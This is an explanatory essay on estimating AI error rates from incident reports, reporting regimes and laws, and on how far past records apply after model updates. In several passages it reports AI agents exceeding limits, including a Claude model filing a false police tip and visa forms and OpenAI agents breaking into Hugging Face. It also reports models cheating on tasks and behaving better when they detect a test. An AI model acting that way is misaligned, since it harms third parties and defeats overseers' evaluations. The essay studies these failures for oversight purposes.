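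Healthcare offers some evidence on how much goes unreported. The Association of Health Care Journalists, summarising a 2026 list of patient safety concerns, reports that health systems capture only about half of the events that harm patients. AI errors may be harder to notice than most. ECRI, the US patient safety nonprofit that compiled the list, surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Because these percentages count people rather than outputs, a manager whose hospital produces a million AI notes a year counts the same as one whose clinic produces a thousand.

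### Estimating what nobody reported

Two overlapping sources of reports can give an estimate of the total. Suppose a hospital's own system records 60 AI incidents in a year, a patient hotline records 40, and 12 appear in both. The hotline picked up 12 of the hospital's 60 incidents, or 20%. If it picks up 20% of all incidents, its 40 reports imply a total of

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two sources together found 88 different incidents, and about 112 more are missing from both, for an estimated total of 200. This method, called capture-recapture, is also used by ecologists to count fish in a lake. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents appear in both sources, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 140 to 300.

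The method assumes that an incident's presence in one source makes it neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. Serious incidents usually break this assumption, because people report them everywhere. The same 60, 40 and 12 reports could break down like this:

| Incidents | Hospital | Hotline | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 15 | 12 | 9 | 20 |
| Minor | 45 | 28 | 3 | 420 |
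| All together | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |

Estimating each group separately gives a total of 440 incidents, more than twice the pooled estimate of 200, though the estimate for minor incidents depends on just three matches. The pooled estimate is also too low if one source copies from the other. It is too high if people who have told the hospital see no need to call the hotline. If their not calling halved the number of matches from 12 to 6, the estimate would double to 400.

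It is also difficult to tell which reports describe the same incident when they lack dates or places. Neither source can include an error that nobody could notice, such as a symptom missing from a note when no recording exists, so the estimate leaves such errors out however well the sources overlap.

### How reporting systems compare

The table compares six incident-reporting systems. NASA runs the aviation one for the US aviation regulator. The last two collect incidents involving AI of any kind. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of them.

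| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | Is exposure known? | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | Named manufacturers and operators, by order | A crash soon after the system was in use, with a death, hospital trip or airbag deployment, among other triggers | Only if a company publishes its miles | Individual crashes, with some details removed |
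| US medical device reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, by law | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | No | Individual reports |
| ECRI's network | Healthcare staff and organisations, voluntarily | A suspected error or near miss | No | Hazard reports and yearly lists |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily | Anything they consider unsafe | Flights yes, but not the share of events reported | Reports without names |
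| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with editors who review entries | Alleged harm, or near harm, involving AI | No | Entries that name the alleged parties |
| OECD's incident monitor | Software that scans the news | Coverage of an incident or hazard | No | Entries with AI-written summaries |

Crash reports come closest to giving an error rate. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, covers self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that a crash can count if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies therefore don't have to decide whether their software was to blame. An airbag deployment is hard to miss, and the order makes it risky not to report one. Because crashes are almost certain to be noticed and reported, dividing the number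 of reports by miles driven approximates the crash rate, which is why Waymo's published mileage is valuable. In *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (May 2026), NHTSA sought approval for three more years of reporting.

Medical device reports are much harder to interpret. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports made to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2010 to 2023 to 823 devices that use AI. A system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but this conflicts with its own table, in which the four most-reported product categories account for only 82%.

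The two products may have more reports because they have more users or because their makers report more carefully, not because they are worse than the rest. Babic and colleagues warn that nobody can compare the safety of devices without knowing how often people use them. The other devices' short records are equally ambiguous, since a device would have few reports if nobody used it or if nobody noticed its errors.

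The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the event's location, and 32% gave no date, so researchers would struggle to match them with a second source. Two reports recorded a death, but in one the family later said the device was not involved, and in the other there was no sign that it was. Even when a device did contribute to an injury, the cause might have been its hardware rather than its AI. The FDA's categories don't help, because they were designed for faults such as a broken part. An AI tool that works well on average but badly for one group of patients, or slowly gets worse as the mix of patients changes, may never have an identifiable "malfunction". *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports using an international list of 27 kinds of device problem, which puts AI in the same category as all other software.

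ECRI has taken reports of problems with medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a way to report AI errors. The service is free and confidential, accepts reports of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient, and tells each reporter what its investigators found. It is therefore a more useful source than the FDA's reporting system on errors by AI scribes and chatbots, many of which the FDA doesn't regulate as devices. ECRI notes that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs. Its own reports won't show that rate unless hospitals also supply the total number of outputs.

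The two general collections depend largely on what becomes public. Entry 1499 in the AI Incident Database, about a law firm's use of AI in May 2026, groups two reports under one incident, which keeps a widely covered event from being counted many times. A person edited the entry, and software assigned its risk category. The OECD's monitor relies more on automation. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) has an AI-generated summary, a machine-written reason for its label, and a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. Because both collections rely heavily on news coverage, they tend to include the same famous cases, so an estimate of total incidents based on their overlap would probably be far too low.

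### Confidentiality and blame

Publishing the number of incident reports from each named organization can penalize those that report honestly. Suppose one hospital makes 100 errors and reports 60, while another makes 300 and reports 30. A newspaper that ranked them by reports would call the second hospital twice as safe, although it made three times as many errors. The first hospital's managers would have a reason to discourage reporting. According to the trade magazine 24x7, ECRI's 2026 list of concerns includes a culture of blame among the obstacles to reporting.

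Aviation keeps incident reporting separate from punishment. NASA receives the reports, removes anything that identifies the reporter and has no power to fine anyone. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so a pilot can't escape responsibility for a crash by reporting it. Similar rules could protect a clinician who reports failing to spot an AI tool's wrong dose, without protecting the tool's maker from a lawsuit.

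Confidentiality makes outside checking harder, though. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), a report on its Claude models, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names is reasonable while a weakness remains unfixed. But researchers can't match an anonymous incident with the victim's own report, so a regulator would need to hold the full version. It could then publish counts by kind of failure, together with exposure, without revealing who reported what.

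### What AI laws require

New laws require some AI developers to report incidents, mainly extreme ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main dates and deadlines for California and New York, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the EU's new dates.

| Law | Applies from | Who must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days |
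| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of those systems | 15 days |

California's law covers "critical safety incidents", including loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk has the same 50-person threshold as in Illinois, and also covers damage of over a billion dollars. New York's definition is similar. The EU requires reports at a lower threshold, which includes one death or serious harm to one person's health, and sets shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. This duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices. A July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems, with the later date for AI built into regulated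 products, so the reporting duty will mostly matter from the new dates.

The EU already imposes a separate reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* compares how the EU and California handled a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold. GovAI also points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation, so a regulator may receive a notice without learning why the failure happened.

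A wrong dose in a patient's letter would usually fall outside all these rules. Even if the patient went to hospital, one injury is far from a catastrophe, and a language model that gets a number wrong is not out of control. Software that only drafts letters may not count as high-risk in the EU or as a medical device in the United States. Even if 10,000 patients at different clinics each received a slightly wrong dose, each incident could still fall well below the 50-person threshold. If a pharmacist catches the mistake in time, there may be no injury to report.

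High thresholds make sense for an agency that has to investigate every report, since it would get little done if each wrong appointment time required a notice. But a hospital can't take a lack of state reports as evidence that a model writes accurate letters, because those reports were never meant to cover such errors.

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process, and that three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

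The order's force is unclear. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that officials called disclosure a national security obligation but specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Aviation has a similar arrangement, but it also has a neutral body to receive the reports. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report.

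### A false police tip

One incident in Anthropic's October report shows how long an error can go unnoticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, asked for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in and submitted the form as if it were a witness who recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area".

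Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the timeline. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, and reached this supposedly lower-risk kind of test last. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The tip was still in the police department's spam folder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the incident until Anthropic told them.

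The spam filter limited the harm, but it also removed the victim's best chance of noticing the error. Only Anthropic had transcripts that showed who wrote the tip, so the incident could become known only if the company read them and disclosed it. In the same period, the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Aydogan reports that Anthropic notified the department on 8 October, about five months after the first application.

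A reporting deadline would have made little difference to the police. Deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, not when it happens. Anthropic notified the police nine days after discovering the tip, which would have met a 15-day deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have saved six of the 81 days between the tip and the notification. A developer would have to search its logs more often to shorten the 72 days before discovery, for example by flagging every form that an agent submits to a real website. The tip was also well below the thresholds in the state laws because it injured nobody.

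Delays like this also make the latest counts too low, as in the public database of false court citations. Reports should give the dates of both the event and its discovery, so that analysts can estimate how many recent incidents are still undiscovered.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal and says most of them involved Claude working around an obstacle instead of stopping. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company has turned off live internet access for its internal tests. The police department called the delay unacceptable. The two views are compatible, because a two-month blind spot can be unsafe even when one case turns out to be harmless.

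### Finding unknown kinds of failure

The tip can't show how often Claude sends false statements. To measure that, someone would need to know how many webpages it worked on and check all the transcripts or a random sample of them. But the tip did show a kind of failure that the test's rules didn't clearly cover, a made-up witness statement. According to Novaknown, Anthropic's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and "destructive" submissions.

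The main strength of incident reports is that they can describe failures nobody thought to look for, whereas an auditor usually checks for errors that someone has already defined. A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible, regardless of how much the system is used. Reports can also help identify a cause. Babic and colleagues found that many of the complaints about the microbe-identification system seemed to stem from gaps in its library of known microbes, which gives the manufacturer something specific to fix.

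One report can also lead to others. Matias and Zhang (2026) recount in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the OpenAI break-in, developers quickly found similar, previously undiscovered or undisclosed incidents. The number of known incidents rose because people knew what to search for, so the rise was not evidence that models had suddenly become more dangerous.

Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting that extends beyond the largest developers. Anyone can download an open model and run it as an agent, and then the developer may have no logs to search. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. The owner of an infected computer might be the first person able to report it, but has no role under rules that apply only to large developers.

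Once a report has revealed a new kind of failure, an organisation can often measure how common it is. Suppose a patient tells the clinic that her letter contains the test results of someone with the same surname. If 4 of the clinic's 10,000 letters have this error, a random sample of 200 would have had a 92% chance of including none of them. Now that the clinic knows about the error, it can have software compare the patient number on every letter with the number on the test results, find the other three, and calculate a rate of 1 in 2,500. It can then run the same comparison on each new letter before sending it.

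## What a past record says about a changed model

The clinic's rate of 1 wrong-patient letter in 2,500 applies to the version of the system that wrote those letters. If the supplier replaces that version, the clinic has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. Readers of published field studies face the same decision, because suppliers have often replaced the tested system by the time a study appears.

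### How old the evidence is

Kraishan's study of coding agents, published on 17 September 2026, used pull requests from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, so even the newest were more than 13 months old at publication. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used agent pull requests from the same seven months. Kraishan's 90-day follow-up explains only part of the delay, since it ended almost 11 months before publication.

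Requiring a follow-up period also excludes the most recent data. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to drop 67 of the 130 merged Claude Code pull requests in their data because developers had merged them too late to allow 30 days of observation.

Models changed a lot in the meantime. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. At that rate, the horizon grows about 14-fold in 13.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, which would put the growth between 11-fold and 18-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain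 and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

New versions also arrive faster than most users can build a record. Anthropic dated its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026 and released the next version ten weeks later, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a clinic checks r letters a month and each version lasts T months, the lowest upper bound that a version's own clean record can reach is

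3/(rT)

At 200 checks a month, the clinic checks about 460 letters in the ten weeks each version lasts. Even if it finds no errors, the upper bound on that version's error rate is 3/460, or about 0.65%. The clinic could therefore check letters for years without showing that any version's error rate is below the 0.42% threshold from the cost rule.

### Updates that break what worked

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average and still fail on cases that the old version got right. Researchers call these cases negative flips. Because of them, an old clean record may not be a safe guide to the new version. Suppose an old version handles 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a new one fixes 60 of the failures but breaks 30 of the successes. The error rate falls from 10% to 7%, but 30 of the 70 errors are in cases where users had learned to trust the model.

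Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed. The new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, or at least 8% for every update.

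One of the flips was in simple arithmetic. A teacher gives 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay 15 dollars each. The old model correctly calculated that the teacher earns 7,425 dollars a week. The new one answered 2,925, the total for Saturday and only one weekday.

The same update can help or harm depending on the user's instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades of how relevant search results were with people's grades. With one fixed set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% on the first of two datasets. With another set of instructions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%.

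Under the first set of instructions, 28.0% of judgements across both datasets were negative flips, which GPT-5 Mini got wrong and its predecessor had got right. The paper describes this figure as a share of the predecessor's correct judgements, but the fall in accuracy fits only if it is a share of all judgements. In that case, GPT-5 Mini failed on nearly half of the judgements its predecessor had got right. Small updates produced fewer negative flips, with only 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. An auditor who uses an AI judge therefore has to measure its accuracy again when the judge's model changes.

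Some flips happen by chance. If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt at every case, comparing two of its own runs will show negative flips (a success followed by a failure) in an average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases. Both studies used settings that remove most randomness, but few users do. A comparison of versions should therefore include two runs of the old one, to measure how often its results differ by chance.

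Suppliers acknowledge that behaviour changes between models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells customers that the model behaves differently from earlier ones and gives advice on instructions written for those models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models describes their results on its standard safety tests as "mixed" compared with Claude Mythos 5.

### Carrying evidence forward

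The easiest way to find cases that the new version breaks is to rerun old ones. If the clinic has kept 400 audited letters and the patient files behind them, it can have the new version write the same letters and look for changed facts. The set should include both past failures, to show where the new version improves, and past successes, to show where it does worse. Old cases won't show how the new version handles requests nobody made before.

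Running the old and new versions side by side on current work avoids that problem. Staff keep using the old version's letters while the new version drafts its own from the same files, and reviewers read only the cases where the two differ in substance. Suppose the clinic knows from an audit that the old version errs in 3% of letters, and that 30 out of 1,000 pairs differ. If the new version is right in 20 of these and the old one in 10, the new version makes 10 fewer errors, so its error rate is about 2%.

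Reading 30 pairs takes far less time than reading 2,000 letters, but the comparison measures only the difference between the versions, so reviewers won't see an error if both versions give the same wrong dose. With the new version better in 20 pairs and the old one better in 10, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about zero to 2 percentage points, so the clinic can't yet be sure that the new version is better. Running two versions side by side is also harder for agents that take actions. Two agents can't both book the same appointment, so one of them has to work in a simulation.

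An organisation could also keep the old version for cases where the new one is likely to introduce errors. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three examples they highlight, because the old model failed on cases that the new one would have got right.

None of these methods replaces a fresh random sample after each update, but old data can reduce the size of the sample. Under the assumptions of the rule of three, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)^n. To discount old evidence, a statistician raises this to a power w between 0 and 1, which gives (1 − p)^(wn). Each old case then counts as a fraction w of a new one. With a weight of 0.25, 2,000 clean cases count as 500, and the upper bound on the error rate rises from 0.15% to 0.6%. Adding m new clean cases gives

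upper bound = 3/(wn + m)

The table shows the result for 2,000 old letters and 250 new ones, all clean.

| Weight on old letters | Old letters count as | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.24% |
| 0.25 | 500 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 0.67% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2% |

No formula gives the right weight for the old letters, but it is easier for the clinic to work out how high the weight would have to be to change its decision. The clinic reaches its 0.42% threshold only if each old letter counts as at least 0.24 of a new one. That weight might be reasonable after a small update that changed almost nothing in a side-by-side run, but not after a switch to another supplier's model.

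Discounts also compound. With a weight of 0.25 per update, letters from two versions ago count a sixteenth as much as current ones. If the clinic checks the same number of letters for every version, all the earlier letters together count for at most a third of one version's sample.

Discounting accounts for uncertainty about whether the old record still applies, but it can't correct for a fault the update introduced. If 3 of the 250 new letters contain errors, those letters alone give an upper bound of 3.1% on the error rate. Adding the old letters at a weight of 0.25 would lower that bound to about 1%, even though three errors after 2,000 clean letters suggest something has gone wrong. The clinic should decide in advance what result would make it drop the old data.

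### The FDA's plans for future changes

In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to a medical device normally needs the FDA to review it first. Since December 2022, the law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the original device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI software, from December 2024, sets out three parts:

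- a description of the planned changes;
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the tests and the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control the risks.

For example, the maker of software that finds tumours on scans might plan to retrain it on images from more hospitals. The protocol could require each new version to find at least as many tumours as the last on a separate set of scans, with no more than a stated number of false alarms. Only versions that pass can go to hospitals.

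The main strength of this approach is that the company commits to the pass mark before seeing the results. But the company should compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version. If each update may be up to 1 percentage point worse than the one before, performance could fall 5 points over five updates without any of them failing a test.

The plans suit narrow software whose maker controls the training. A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose language model can't describe in advance what that firm will change. The plans also have to keep the device within its intended use. Many AI scribes and chatbots aren't regulated devices, but hospitals could still borrow the idea by specifying in a contract which tests a supplier must pass before it switches versions.

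### Changes outside the model

An error rate can also change while the model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies what happens when a developer replaces only the search component that finds documents for the model. It cites earlier research showing that a search system can improve on average and still do worse on some queries. A record should therefore name the search tools and instructions as well as the model.

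A system's success can change the mix of cases it receives. In the audit example, the clinic's system made errors in 1% of routine letters and 20% of complicated ones, and a tenth of the letters were complicated. If staff come to trust the system and give it more complicated letters, raising their share to 30%, the overall error rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7%. New users can have a similar effect if they word their requests differently or leave out information that experienced staff would include.

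Wider permissions increase the loss from each error. Suppose the clinic lets the system change prescriptions as well as describe them, and the average loss rises fivefold. Checking then becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.08% instead of 0.42%, so the clinic needs 3,600 error-free cases instead of 720 to show that the rate is low enough to skip checking.

Finally, reviewers may check less carefully. If a system's error rate falls from 1% to 0.6% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 30%, the share of finished letters with errors rises from 0.40% to 0.42%. The clinic can detect such a drop in the catch rate by planting a few known errors each month. It can track the case mix and the system's permissions from its own logs, without judging any letters.

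### Models that behave differently when tested

A record predicts future behaviour only if the system behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Some models can now tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and scored how strongly the belief that it was being tested affected its actions. The scores indicated that this belief had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

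cheema objects that this doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test transcripts, and behaves perfectly in 43% of them only because it has detected the test. Its rate when it suspects nothing would then be 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. The gap would be larger if weaker suspicions also improved its behaviour.

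*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment on one task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

Telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a test would have led evaluators to understate its rate of cheating almost fivefold. But peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Telling a model that it is in a test also differs from letting it work that out, and the line that told it may have acted partly as a reminder to behave. Even without that line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement was probably real.

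Developers rely on past records too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden flaws. It acknowledges limitations: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. The September system card raised Anthropic's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests.

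Auditing ordinary work largely avoids the problem. If an auditor samples letters from the clinic's log after the system has written them, the system has no information while writing about which ones will be checked. The risk is greater when a whole trial takes place under review. The system may have evidence of the review, either from instructions stating that a physician approves every decision or from earlier corrections. Reviewers also stop an agent's early mistakes from leading to later ones, and users may be more careful about what they ask for during a trial. The error rate could therefore rise when review ends.

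Utah could check this in its staged prescription trial by comparing error rates in the first two phases, because in phase two physicians review renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy. With the 2.2% rate of flagged renewals as a baseline, the state would need about 1,000 reviewed renewals in each phase to detect a doubling, far more than Doctronic completed in its first nine months.

### Whether old records are too pessimistic

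People who expect AI to keep improving can reply that an old error rate overstates the current one. If the systems in a 2025 study have far better successors, a team that waits for newer data may waste months checking good work.

For tasks that a computer can check, this is often right. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much in other work. Developers can train a model intensively on tasks with automatic checks because a computer can score every attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project.

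METR's latest results also show that models perform worse on work that requires judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) takes the objection further by comparing benchmark-based estimates with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimate of task length was 33 times OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times Google's. This gap doesn't prove that real-world performance is improving slowly, since both figures could double at the same pace. Naam also argues that from June to October, OpenAI's figure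 grew much more slowly than forecasts implied, but four months is a short period.

Improvement also varies between suppliers, so users cannot assume that every update will bring a similar gain. In Epoch's trials on its own staff's work, Claude Fable's score rose by 17 points between the October and November results, while GPT-6 Astra's successor scored no higher than Astra.

A coding team can test the optimistic view on its own work. If a model's chance of failure builds up at a constant rate over the length of a task, doubling the time horizon halves the error rate on short tasks. A 14-fold longer horizon would then cut the rate of verified fixes for agents' merged code from 3.7% to about 0.3%. METR's data don't establish this relationship between horizon and error rate, but the team can easily check the prediction by following 250 merged changes for 30 days. About 9 would need a fix at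 the old rate, and probably none or one at the predicted rate.
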